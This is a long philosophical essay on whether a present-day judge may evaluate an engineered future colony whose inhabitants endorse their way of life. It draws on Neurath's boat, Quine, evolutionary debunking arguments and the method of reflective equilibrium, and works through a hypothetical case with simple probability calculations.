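# Judging futures from within one's own values: Neurath's boat and the standpoint reply

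## The problem of judging a future whose inhabitants approve of it

Someone who plans a settlement or compares possible long-run futures has to judge whether a way of life would be good without being able to ask the people who will live it. This is harder when those people are engineered descendants, successors whose makers deliberately shaped their values. They may approve of their way of life on reflection, and this endorsement may be exactly what their makers set out to produce. A present judge, someone alive now who evaluates such a society, may still find it repugnant, but nobody alive now chose the forces that shaped their own values either.

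One answer to this problem, the standpoint reply, is that every evaluation starts from the values the evaluator already has, so having values with an accidental history does not disqualify anyone from judging. (The name is unrelated to feminist standpoint theory.) The image that goes with this answer comes from the Austrian social scientist and philosopher Otto Neurath (1882–1945), who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea while standing on it.

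### An invented colony

A hypothetical colony, centuries from now, has a million inhabitants. Its founders engineered their descendants to want neither privacy nor exclusive attachments. Nobody there wants a door that closes, or a partner or best friend who is theirs more than anyone else's. When the colonists think over their way of life, 98 percent endorse it and the other 20,000 people do not.

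The case has two versions. In version A, the colonists can study what their founders did, argue about it and reverse it. In version B, the founders also removed all curiosity about the choice. Colonists in version B can still reflect on many things, such as the length of communal meals, but they will never think to ask why nobody wants a door.

Approval is 98 per cent in both versions, so a judge who only counts approval has to treat them alike. Most readers will probably feel that the approval in version A should count for more. That feeling may reflect something important, or it may just reflect a value we happen to hold, since we prize curiosity and the colonists of version B do not miss it.

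### The symmetry objection and the standpoint reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on the method of adjusting moral judgments and principles until they agree, quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's worry that what we accept is "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality". Elgin's worry concerns one party's convictions. The symmetry objection brings in a second party, whose convictions have a history that is accidental in the same way:

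1. Forces that present judges did not choose, such as upbringing and culture, shaped their values.
2. Forces that the colonists did not choose, namely the founders' designs, shaped theirs.
3. If an unchosen origin discredits the colonists' values, it discredits the present judges' values too.
4. A judge may privilege one of two sets of values only on a ground that presupposes neither set.
5. Present judges have no such ground. Their case against the colony draws at some point on the worth of privacy or of exclusive love, and the colonists care about neither.
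6. Therefore present judges may not privilege their own values over the colonists'.

Premise 3 rules out the most obvious candidate for a neutral ground, namely that somebody manufactured the colonists' values.

The standpoint reply goes as follows:

1. To evaluate a society is to apply some values to it.
2. The only values an evaluator has to begin with are the ones that evaluator now holds.
3. Every evaluator's present values have a contingent origin. This goes for the colonists, and for whoever presses the symmetry objection.
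4. A condition that no evaluator could ever meet does not disqualify any evaluator in particular.
5. Therefore the contingent origin of their values does not disqualify present judges.

The two sides can agree about the history, but they disagree about premise 4 of the objection, which demands a ground for judgment that presupposes neither set of values. If evaluators start with only their present values, as the reply claims, then nobody has ever judged anything from such a ground, and a defender of the reply concludes that the demand is a bad one.

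This argument is not quite complete, because a demand that nobody can meet may show that nobody should judge. If nobody in a dark room can see the clock, it doesn't follow that everyone's guess about the time is good enough to act on. The defender can answer that abstaining is also a choice, and that anyone who recommends it relies on some value, such as fairness between parties with equal claims, which also has an accidental history. I think this shows that abstention is not a neutral position.

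The standpoint reply doesn't work against an objector who appeals to the judge's own values. Such an objector might say that the judge believes in treating like cases alike, and that these cases are alike by the judge's own standards. This objection doesn't depend on neutral ground, so the judge has to show that the cases differ.

The reply also entitles more people to judge than its defenders may want. A colonist who pities us for our locked doors can follow the same five steps and be equally entitled.

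### Neurath's ship

According to Poettinger (*The Uses of Rationality*, 2017), Neurath first used the ship metaphor in 1913, in an essay on the economics of war. He was criticizing scholars who claimed to have a complete and faultless system. He argued that no science can deduce everything else from a few indisputable statements, and that starting from scratch does not help, because the defects get into the premises as well. In a lecture that year, he took up Descartes's advice that travellers lost in a forest should pick a direction and keep to it. Descartes meant this for practical life, where people must act before they know enough, but Neurath extended it to thought. In his view, a person can replace one or a few of the propositions that make up a picture of the world, but never all of them.

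The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains his term "pseudorationalism" as the ideal of settling every decision by formal reasoning and calculation, with no awareness of how limited our insight is. A judge who will not evaluate the colony without a neutral ground comes close to that description.

The 1921 version, which Poettinger quotes, gives the clearest description of how the repairs work. When the sailors remove a beam, they must replace it at once, and the rest of the ship supports them while they work. With old timber and driftwood they can eventually renew the whole ship, but only gradually. The passage comes from *Anti-Spengler*, a polemic against Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of the rise and decline of cultures. In the abstract to the English edition, Neurath (1973) warns that whoever wants perfect insight before acting will never act: "We must advance,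 even without certainty!"

According to the 2018 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, Neurath also argued that radical relativism is ruled out in practice, because historical accident gives communities the shared constraints that make communication and knowledge possible. That may be true of two human cultures, which have a great deal in common. It is less reassuring about the colony, because founders who edit what their descendants want can remove some of that common ground.

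The best-known version of the boat image comes from Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, a paper written against his colleague Rudolf Carnap. A protocol sentence records an observation and names the observer, such as a report that Otto perceived a table in the room at 3:15. Carnap held that such sentences need no verification. Neurath answered by imagining a scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once, recording with the left that there was nothing in the room but a table and with the right that at the same moment there was nothing in it but a bird. Science cannot keep both records, so even an observation report may have to be discarded. When a new sentence conflicts with the accepted system, inquirers may discard the sentence or change the system to fit it. They have no blank slate to start from, just as the sailors in Neurath's image never reach a dry dock where they could take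 their ship apart and rebuild it from the best materials.

A few pages later, Neurath observed that people cling to their own protocols more stubbornly than to other people's, and called this a historical accident of no real significance. He imagined a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever a protocol contradicts the rest of the system, and added that it makes no difference whose protocols go in or who rebuilds the machine. This should trouble defenders of the standpoint reply, since the text that gave us the sailors offers no justification for preferring a sentence because it is one's own.

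It is unclear how far this applies to values. Two observation reports about the same room can contradict each other, and then at least one must be rejected. A present judge who wants privacy and a colonist who does not want it contradict each other only if one says that a life without privacy is bad and the other denies it.

### Quine's use of the image

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made Neurath's boat famous among English-speaking philosophers. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) used it to argue against rebuilding our talk of physical things from a more basic language of pure sense experience. He thought the project fails because we have no more familiar language to go back to. Even the claim that vision gives us only two-dimensional patches of colour, he argued, rests on what we know about eyes and surfaces. For Quine, philosophers and scientists are in the same boat, which stays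 afloat because each alteration leaves most of it intact.

In another passage of the book, reproduced on the page *Willard V. Quine on Objectivity*, Quine denied that philosophers have any vantage point outside the conceptual scheme they examine: "There is no such cosmic exile." Philosophers can improve the scheme from within by looking for coherence and simplicity, as any theorist does.

Quine wrote that we are "limited in how we can start", but not in where we may finish. He criticised philosophers who treat ordinary language as sacred, and allowed that inquiry could even end by denying that ordinary physical objects such as tables and stones exist, in a refined sense of "exist". By the same reasoning, a judge who starts out valuing privacy may end up no longer valuing it.

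### What the image leaves open

In Neurath's image, the sailors have no dry dock and can replace any plank, but not all the planks at once. The image does not imply that the present ship is a good one. Neurath expected vagueness to remain in the structure however long the work went on, and to increase in one place when the sailors reduced it in another. The image also implies nothing about the ship's course. A crew can rebuild a slave ship at sea by the same method as a hospital ship. In a 1944 version, which Poettinger also quotes, the sailors do not even agree on what they are building, and nobody can foresee how the work will end.

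Neurath and Quine were also writing about knowledge, mainly scientific knowledge, where evidence limits how a theory can be revised. Quine described the freedom to revise a theory as freedom to do so "while saving the data". It is much less obvious what would reveal a fault in a set of values, as a leak reveals a bad plank in a ship. Philosophers who applied the image to ethics and politics have had to find a substitute for data. In reflective equilibrium, confident moral judgments partly fill that role, while Richard Rorty used the boat to address the question of whom one can hope to convince.

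Even so, the image helps distinguish the two versions of the colony. In version A the colonists are a crew with all their tools, while in version B the founders have made some of the planks permanent by ensuring that nobody will ever look at them. A present judge can object to that without mentioning privacy or love. The objection isn't neutral, since it depends on caring whether a crew can repair its ship. But it applies only to version B, and a judge who has nothing against communal living could make it.

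### Starting, relying and superiority

People who defend their values with the boat often run three claims together:

- We must start from our own values.
- We may rely on them, which means acting on the verdicts they lead to.
- They are better than other values, for instance the colonists'.

The first claim does not entail the second. In *Boarding Neurath's Boat*, Verhaegh finds the same gap in Quine's naturalism, the view that philosophy has no standpoint of its own outside science. Quine rejects every detached perspective and provisionally accepts our best inherited theories, but these two commitments are logically independent. A sceptic could agree that there is no outside view and still deny that we have any right to the theories we inherited. A moral sceptic could likewise agree that a present judge has to begin with the value of privacy and still deny that the judge may act on it.

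On Verhaegh's reading, Quine argues from empiricism that if all our information about the world comes through the senses, and science is our best attempt to account for that information, then we have reason to begin by presuming that science is largely right. The argument is circular because empiricism is itself a finding of science, and Quine accepted this. A present judge needs a comparable reason to think that inherited values have been serving whatever purpose values have. If that reason is also circular, the colonists can probably defend their own values with a similar circular argument.

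Claiming that one way of life is superior is a further step. People who compare the two by their own society's standards will usually rank their own higher, whether they live now or in the colony, so we learn little from either result. But people sometimes admire a society more generous than their own and conclude, from values they already hold, that its values are better.

The difference matters in practice. A judge who claims only to rely on present values might refuse to help found the colony. The judge would need the claim of superiority, or something close to it, to tell a million people who already live there that they are wrong about their own lives.

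The claim about starting is the easiest of the three to defend, because anyone who denies it has to describe an evaluator who begins with no values at all and still manages to prefer one thing to another. The hard part is getting from there to relying, and from relying to superiority. A present judge who tries it on the colony has these decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. whether the origin of the judge's own values disqualifies them;
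2. how to correct those values before relying on them;
3. to whom the judge owes a justification of the verdict;
4. whether a society so distant is open to judgment at all;
5. how far the judge may favour their own kind;
6. whether the verdict is parochial, discounting the colonists or their reasons merely because they are not ours;
7. how much weight to give to the values of the people who will live there.

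## Checking whether the origin of one's values disqualifies one from judging

Before judging the colony, a present-day judge has to decide whether the history of their own values disqualifies them. People raise this doubt in ordinary arguments when they say "you only think that because of where you grew up". In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) starts with a harmless case, in which a man believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This explains his belief and also gives grounds for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Other explanations give a cause but no grounds. If a judge values privacy because they grew up in a house with doors, their upbringing explains the conviction but doesn't show that privacy is worth having.

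### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

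Every belief has some irrelevant influence in its history, so if such influences always made beliefs irrational, hardly any belief would be rational. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that a belief's history does not matter, and that a person with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing pointed them the right way. Vavova thinks this goes too far, because someone who learns that a hypnotist implanted their belief about the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though hypnosis is an irrelevant influence.

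She makes the point with an invented experiment. A volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly people, finds it convincing and buys a dog for a grandmother. An email then explains that half the volunteers saw a video with subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that all of them accepted that reading. The experimenters will not reveal who was in which half. The volunteer cannot sensibly answer that pet therapy does work and that it was lucky to have seen the cue-free video. The experimenter could reasonably say much the same thing, because tampering with the experimenter's mind is only conceivable, whereas the volunteer has evidence that makes tampering probable.

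This matters for the symmetry objection because, on Vavova's account, an unchosen origin discredits someone only when it gives a reason to expect error. Suppose the founders removed the wish for privacy because supervision is cheaper without doors. Their reason had nothing to do with whether privacy is good. Founders who spent decades comparing lives with and without privacy before designing their descendants accordingly would have acted more like teachers. Values are manufactured in both cases, but only the first history gives a reason to doubt them.

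According to Vavova, White holds that an origin story gives us reason to doubt a belief only when it draws on something else, chiefly disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that equally able people at Harvard think he is wrong. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, there would be no dissenters, but people who found out would still have reason to distrust their beliefs. Her reply seems right. But if White is right about disagreement, and also right to doubt that merely possible disagreement should worry us, then a colony that exists only in a plan gives a present judge little to worry about.

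The case would be different if the colonists actually existed. Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that disagreement is more telling when the parties otherwise agree on more. A friend who disagrees with us about abortion but agrees on other moral and political matters gives us more reason to reconsider than a psychopath who disagrees about everything. The founders changed only two wants, so the colonists may be more like the friend.

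### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has influenced the whole system of human values. People in very different cultures judge that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few offspring. She thinks selection influenced values indirectly, by acting on simple urges like those chimpanzees seem to have, which later shaped people's reflective judgments. If we had evolved more like social insects, she suggests, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and value our own survival only when it was useful to the community. These imagined creatures somewhat resemble the colonists. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and asks what would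 follow if something like them were true.

Street challenges realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to these truths, and she argues that neither possible answer works.

The realist may say that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable. In that case, selection acted on our values as wind and tides act on a boat whose crew want to reach Bermuda. The boat may get there, but only by chance, and most of our values are likewise probably mistaken.

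Alternatively, the realist may say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise what was really good. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. A better explanation is that people who judged that they should help their children did help them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. This explanation is simpler because it needs no independent truths about value. She also finds it clearer, and thinks it better accounts for why people make these particular judgments.

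One objection is that centuries of reflection may have corrected for evolution's influence on our values. Street's response accepts the main premise of the standpoint reply, that reflection always starts from some evaluative standpoint. Reflection tests some values while holding others fixed, she argues, so if illegitimate influence has contaminated all the values we start with, it has also contaminated the ones we use to test the rest. Neurath's sailors would be in this position if every plank and every piece of driftwood had the same rot. Defenders of the standpoint reply find it reassuring that everyone starts from inherited values, but Street thinks that, if realism is true, this is why the problem is so hard to escape.

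Street herself avoids the problem by rejecting realism. On one antirealist view she describes, what a person has reason to do depends on the judgments that person would hold in reflective equilibrium. Evolution cannot then have pushed anyone away from an independent truth, because there is none. A present judge can adopt this view, but so can the colonists, whose reasons would depend on what *they* would accept in reflective equilibrium. The judge could still rely on their own values but would find it much harder to tell the colonists that they are mistaken about their own lives.

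Antirealists may also be vulnerable to the evolutionary challenge. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova reconstructs the challenge without assuming realism. This version assumes only the common view that morality is about more than what helps us survive and reproduce, which many antirealists share.

### How much a judge must set aside

A check on one's values is worthless if it assumes the very thing in doubt. The volunteer cannot use the belief that pet therapy works to show that this belief is sound. Philosophers who write about such cases therefore impose an independence requirement, under which the check must not rely on the suspect belief or on the reasoning behind it. They disagree about how much this requires. Vavova distinguishes two rules:

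- On the demanding rule, people must lose confidence in a belief unless they have a good independent reason to think that they are *not* mistaken.
- On the modest rule, they must lose confidence only to the extent that they have a good independent reason to think that they *are* mistaken.

Under the demanding rule, we should distrust a belief until we have good reason to think it is reliable, while under the modest rule we may trust it until we have good reason to think it is mistaken. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, illustrates this with two people who cast doubt on someone's belief that a wall is green. An optometrist has test results suggesting that the person has blue-green colour blindness, while a sceptic has done no tests and merely points out that all our senses might deceive us. Under both rules, we should take the optometrist's doubt seriously, but only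 the demanding rule requires us to answer the sceptic.

If the evolutionary story gives reason to doubt all of a judge's values, the demanding rule requires the judge to set them all aside and then show, from whatever is left, that they were sound. The judge might still have facts about brains, childhoods and natural selection, but can't tell from those facts whether privacy is good, or even whether pain is bad. The same problem arises with the senses. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we must set aside everything we have learned through any of the senses, we have nothing to test them with. We also lose the theory of evolution, which was the reason for doubting our values in the first place.

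White is suspicious of such demanding rules for a similar reason. According to Vavova, White concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to endorse our own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks this concedes too much, because it might also excuse the volunteer from reconsidering. The modest rule avoids general scepticism but still requires the volunteer to reconsider.

Setting aside all our moral judgments also leaves the challenger unable to support the challenge. To show that evolution has misled us about morality, the challenger has to claim that true moral beliefs differ from the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova gives an example: evolution may have favoured suspicion of people who look different, and racial discrimination is wrong. But the claim that racial discrimination is wrong is a moral judgment, so a challenger who has ruled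 out moral judgments cannot use it. In her later paper, Vavova turns this into a dilemma: either moral assumptions are legitimate, and we can use them to find and correct our mistakes, or they are not, and nobody can show that we are likely to be mistaken.

This only stalls the challenge to our values, as Vavova admits, because showing that we have no reason to think our moral beliefs mistaken does not establish that they are accurate. A judge with sound values and a judge whose values were corrupt throughout could both pass the modest test.

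The modest rule also has the odd implication that the more pervasive an influence is, the less it should worry the person under it, because they have fewer unaffected beliefs and values with which to recognise an error. Vavova calls this the Inverse Rule of Debunking and thinks it is a good result, since evidence counts as evidence only against a background of beliefs that we take for granted. But suppose the founders of a colony engineer their descendants' values. If they engineer only one desire, the descendants have plenty of other values to check it with. If they engineer everything, including standards of evidence, the descendants could discover no fault and, under this rule, might carry on with a clear conscience, even though they would be no more likely to be right. An outsider might see what was wrong, but we have no outsider to consult about evolution's influence on us.

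So the judge may go on judging, but gets no assurance from this argument that the judgments are good.

### The same sums for both sides

A small calculation shows how an origin story can weaken a conviction as evidence. Suppose the judge claims that a life without exclusive attachments lacks something valuable, and the colonists deny it. The judge starts with odds of 1 (even chances) and treats their own conviction as evidence. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the judge would have the conviction if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would have it if the claim were false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The corresponding probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

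With a ratio of 4, the odds become 4 and the probability is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose the judge then learns that natural selection or a childhood full of love stories would have produced the conviction whether or not the claim were true. The ratio drops to 1, so the odds return to 1 and the probability falls to 0.5. If the judge then finds a separate reason with a ratio of 3, the odds become 3 and the probability rises to 0.75.

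The colonists can use the same calculation to support their denial of the judge's claim. The table gives each side's probability for that claim, so a low figure means confidence in the colonists' view.

| What each side counts as evidence | Judge | Colonist |
|---|---|---|
| Its own conviction, with ratio 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Its own conviction, now with ratio 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A separate reason for its own view, with ratio 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

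In the second row, the origin stories discredit both convictions equally, so both sides end at 0.5 and should suspend judgment. The judge has no reason here to defer to the colonists. Deferring would mean moving to something like 0.2, which requires counting the judge's own conviction for nothing and the colonists' conviction at full strength. The symmetry objection doesn't justify that. Counting both convictions at full strength also leaves the judge at 0.5, because 4 × 1/4 gives odds of 1.

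The number of colonists makes little difference here. If 980,000 people approve of their way of life because one team of founders designed them to, their convictions are closer to one piece of evidence than to 980,000. The same is true of the billions of people who value exclusive love, to the extent that they do so because of a shared evolutionary past. What the colonists want may matter simply because they want it, but that isn't evidence that they are right.

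An origin story need not reduce the ratio to 1. Suppose a judge whose conviction responds to value would hold it with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, which gives the original ratio of 4. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the judge is like the volunteers who saw the subliminal cues, and would hold the conviction whether or not the claim were true. Averaging the two possibilities, the judge would hold the conviction with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability that the claim is true is then 0.6. The judge should lose a good deal of confidence but need not suspend judgment.

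These figures are invented, and even starting with odds of 1 requires an assumption. Vavova points out that if we can assume nothing about morality, it could be about anything, and then we have no idea how likely we are to be mistaken. A judge who had set aside every value would have no basis for any odds, including 1.

### Whether the separate reason is really separate

The third row of the table depends on finding a reason that the origin story has not already discredited. Some of Street's critics think they have one. They grant that evolution favours survival, not moral truth, but add that survival is good and pain is bad. On their view, natural selection has therefore led us to some true values by accident, and we can use these to correct the rest. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one horn of Street's dilemma is harmless to realists if a certain normative claim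 is true, and that the other is harmless if it is false. Vavova identifies this as the claim that pain is bad. Skarsaune concludes that, either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had.

Street thinks such replies beg the question, since evolution would have led us to think that pain is bad whether or not it is. Vavova compares them to a patient telling the optometrist that there can be no problem with his eyes, because a chair is blue and looks blue to him. But she also sees why the replies are tempting, since it is hard to know what morality would be about if we could not assume that pain is generally bad. She calls the debate an impasse and builds her dilemma so that she does not have to settle it.

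In the calculation, the impasse is a dispute about one number. Suppose the judge finds good evidence that people without exclusive attachments suffer more when they are ill, because nobody in particular looks after them, and gives this evidence a ratio of 3. Street's challenger would object that the evidence supports the judge's claim only if suffering is bad, and that the judge's beliefs about suffering and love have the same evolutionary origin. If that origin discredits both beliefs, the ratio returns to 1 and the probability to 0.5.

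A colonist could not make this objection so easily. The founders did not change their descendants' dislike of suffering, so the judge and the colonist can both use it to examine the values on which they differ. The badness of suffering is not separate from the story about evolution, which covers all human values, but it is separate from the story about what the founders did. A judge who wants to compare two ways of life may therefore not need to refute Street's argument first.

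The colonists can use this too. They might find that exclusive attachments cause a great deal of jealousy and grief, and give that finding a ratio of 3 in their favor. If both findings are sound and independent, they cancel out, and the two sides have to look for more evidence.

### Defects in particular values

Challenges to particular values are stronger than challenges to all of them at once. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* describes a hiring study in which people favoured CVs with stereotypically white names over otherwise identical CVs with stereotypically black names. Someone who learns this has good reason to distrust their own preference for one candidate over another. The study does not threaten their existing belief that names are irrelevant to the job, so they can use that belief to correct the preference.

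Evolutionary explanations are much harder to use against one moral belief without discrediting others. The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have argued that evolution explains why many people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five but would not push someone in front of it. They conclude that we should distrust the intuition against pushing. Vavova answers that if evolution discredits this intuition, it probably also discredits the concern for others that makes us want to save the five. Not everyone accepts that such arguments must discredit too much. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* lists Vavova among several sceptics about using them against particular moral beliefs, but notes that the strategy has become common, for instance against the belief that incest is always wrong.

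An engineered value has a much more specific history than an evolved one. In version A of the colony, the founders' records may show which two wants they removed and why. If the founders wanted cheap supervision, the colonists have a specific reason to doubt their indifference to privacy, and they can check it against nearly all their other values. In this respect, they are better placed than we are to examine our evolved values. They might conclude that the founders had bad motives but that life without doors is good anyway.

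Often the history will be too unclear to settle anything. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* discusses "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The discovery can still be a reason to investigate. The colonists of version B lack the curiosity to investigate, and a present judge can count this as a specific defect in their approval of their way of life. They would have kept approving whether or not anything was wrong with it, so their approval is poor evidence that nothing is.

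The same treatment applies to the judge. Suppose the judge's horror of communal living comes from a film they saw at school, and they learn that a lock manufacturer paid for the film and chose its most alarming scenes. The judge should then trust the horror less and look for other evidence about communal life. This does not discredit the judge's belief that suffering is bad, or their objection to founders who stop their descendants from asking questions, because neither came from the film.

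## Correcting one's values before relying on them

A judge whose values survive questions about their origin may still find that some of them conflict or depend on factual mistakes. Moral philosophers usually look for such faults using the method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their considered judgments, principles and background theories until they cohere. The American political philosopher John Rawls named the method. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022) traces his idea partly to Nelson Goodman's work on logic. Goodman held that we amend a rule if it licenses an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

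### Four steps

Kauppinen and Hirvelä identify eight choices that a user of the method has to make, which yield 256 variants. Most variants follow roughly these steps:

1. Filter the judgments, setting aside those made in ignorance, in fear or anger, or with something to gain.
2. Propose principles that would explain the judgments that remain.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
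4. Widen the search to rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant facts and theories from outside ethics.

In their example, an invented woman, Oona, wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She sets aside her belief that the American economic system is unjust, because she may hold it only out of envy of the very rich. She also believes at first that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. But a principle that fits most of her other beliefs supports only taxes that pay for education and healthcare, so she settles for those. She could instead have kept the belief and changed the principle. Rawls treated even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust as only a provisional fixed point.

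Rawls (1951) gives the most detailed account of the filter in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. His competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the interests at stake from experience or be able to imagine them. Such a judge does not assume that their own preferences measure an interest's worth, and weighs each interest as carefully as if it were their own. Someone judging the colony would have to imagine what communal life means to people who have never felt the need for a door. Rawls also refused to define competence by the conclusions a person reaches, since he wanted to test principles against competent people's judgments, so nobody counts as incompetent merely for liking communal life.

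Rawls counts a judgment as considered only if the judge has looked into the facts, feels certain, and has given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. Other competent judges must also tend to agree. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. By that standard, nobody can make a considered judgment about the colony, because its million inhabitants do not exist and cannot state their side.

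Later philosophers mostly ignored this restriction, and thought experiments are now a standard part of the method. But Rawls had a sensible reason for it. People have had time to reflect on familiar problems, whereas their reaction to a society of people with unfamiliar wants may be little more than surprise. It seems safer to begin with familiar lives and work towards the colony.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

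*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) distinguishes two versions of the method. In the narrow version, people look for principles that match their existing judgments and only smooth out irregularities. In the wide version, they consider every principle they might plausibly accept, with all the relevant arguments, and their sense of justice may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy needs the wide version. Since nobody can complete it, he compared his theory with a few familiar rivals.

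A judge who stopped at narrow equilibrium could quickly condemn the colony. They would start with the conviction that exclusive love matters, adopt the principle that a good life contains it, and find that the two agree.

Norman Daniels developed the wide version in a 1979 paper, reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996). He argued that it could make it easier to choose between moral theories, because background theories can favour one over another. Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate this with theories of what a person is. If people are fundamentally separate, a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people were less deep, a view that makes it easier to accept a theory that adds up everyone's benefits and harms.

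Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires the judgments that support a background theory to differ from the ones that support the moral principle. Otherwise the theory gives the principle no new support. Suppose the judge is sure that a good life needs exclusive love, and also believes that people who never have a partner remain emotionally immature. The second belief gives the principle some new support if the judge learned it from studies of people who live alone, but not if they hold it only because they already accept the principle.

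### Whether to discard hesitant judgments

Rawls also wanted to discard judgments that people make with hesitation. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues against this constraint with an example in which two principles, P and Q, give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone accepts all ten of P's verdicts with little confidence, accepts one of Q's with complete confidence, and has no confidence in Q's other nine. If they discard hesitant judgments at the start, only the one confident judgment remains, and it favors Q over P.

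Knight thinks they should weigh all the judgments instead. He gives no numbers, but a crude count shows that the result depends on the weights. With ten hesitant judgments for P and one confident judgment for Q, P wins by 3 to 1 if a hesitant judgment has three-tenths of the weight of a confident one. If it has a twentieth of the weight, Q wins by 1 to 0.5. The filter removes the hesitant judgments before anyone has weighed them.

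Knight's current entry on the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels some hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. The filter would remove those hesitant judgments, which might have led this person to better views. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends the constraint more modestly, as a practical compromise for people who cannot account for every judgment they make.

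That compromise is riskier when the subject is an unfamiliar way of life, because people tend to be most confident about what they know. A judge may be certain that love between two people is precious, but only half inclined to think that monks and nuns live equally well without it. The judge should keep the tentative thought about monks and nuns, because it may be the more useful one for judging the colony.

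### How an outlook can fail from the inside

The philosopher John McDowell applied Neurath's image to ethics. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that we have a standing obligation to examine our ethical outlook, but can do so only while thinking within it. Facts about human nature do not provide a foundation outside that outlook either. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to hunt together, but this wolf can ask why it should join in, and that need does not automatically give it a reason. A colonist could respond the same way on hearing that human beings have always formed couples.

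Rosalind Hursthouse gave such facts a larger role. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), she argued that people could check their beliefs about which character traits are virtues by asking whether the traits they already admire suit human beings as social animals. She named four ends by which to judge this: individual survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. The results would not convince someone with no ethical outlook, but people who already have one may discover that a trait they admired serves these ends badly.

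Hursthouse considered impersonal benevolence, a concern for others that gives no special place to family or friends. She doubted that it would pass her test, because human beings depend on close bonds to raise children and hold groups together. But the test depends on what the creatures in question are like, and the founders have changed that. A trait that would ruin a human village might work well among people who never feel jealous, so her doubt may not count against the colony.

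An entire outlook could fail too. Bernard Williams suspected that human beings are such an ill-fitting mixture of drives that no way of life will fully satisfy them. Hursthouse took this seriously because, if he was right, no set of traits would pass her test. She thought we have to hope he was wrong.

More ordinary failures involve one value at a time, and people can recognize them without learning anything about where the value came from. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, describes a boy, Ian, who at thirteen bullies another boy, Mark, because Mark's reactions amuse him. Two years later Ian is ashamed. He now pays attention to how much distress he caused, and no longer thinks it matters whether Mark was funny. He came to see his conduct as indefensible once he attended to what he had ignored, without needing a neutral proof that cruelty is wrong.

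Someone might object that saying Ian now attends to the right things begs the question. Lenman accepts that this is a moral claim, but thinks any account of good moral reasoning has to make such claims.

An outlook can fail in this way only if the people who hold it can notice what counts against it. The colonists of version B cannot notice what counts against the founders' choice.

### Trying the method on the colony

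Suppose a present judge begins with the judgment that a life without close attachment is impoverished, and concludes that the colonists' lives are impoverished.

Monastic lives pose a problem for this judgment. Christian monasteries have traditionally discouraged "particular friendships", in which two members grow closer to each other than to the rest of the community. A judge who admires some monks and nuns and does not think their lives impoverished has to revise something. The judge could stop admiring them, or could say that they are attached to God, although an atheist judge may find that less convincing. A simpler repair is to distinguish closeness from exclusiveness, which the judge had been treating as the same thing. A monk who has worked and eaten with the same thirty men for forty years probably knows them very well, and his attachments are close without being exclusive. The founders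 removed only the desire for exclusive attachments.

A monk takes his vows as an adult who knows what he is giving up, and the judge may admire him partly for that sacrifice. The colonists have sacrificed nothing, because the founders chose for them. So the comparison with monks helps to defend the colonists' way of life, but it does little to defend the founders' choice.

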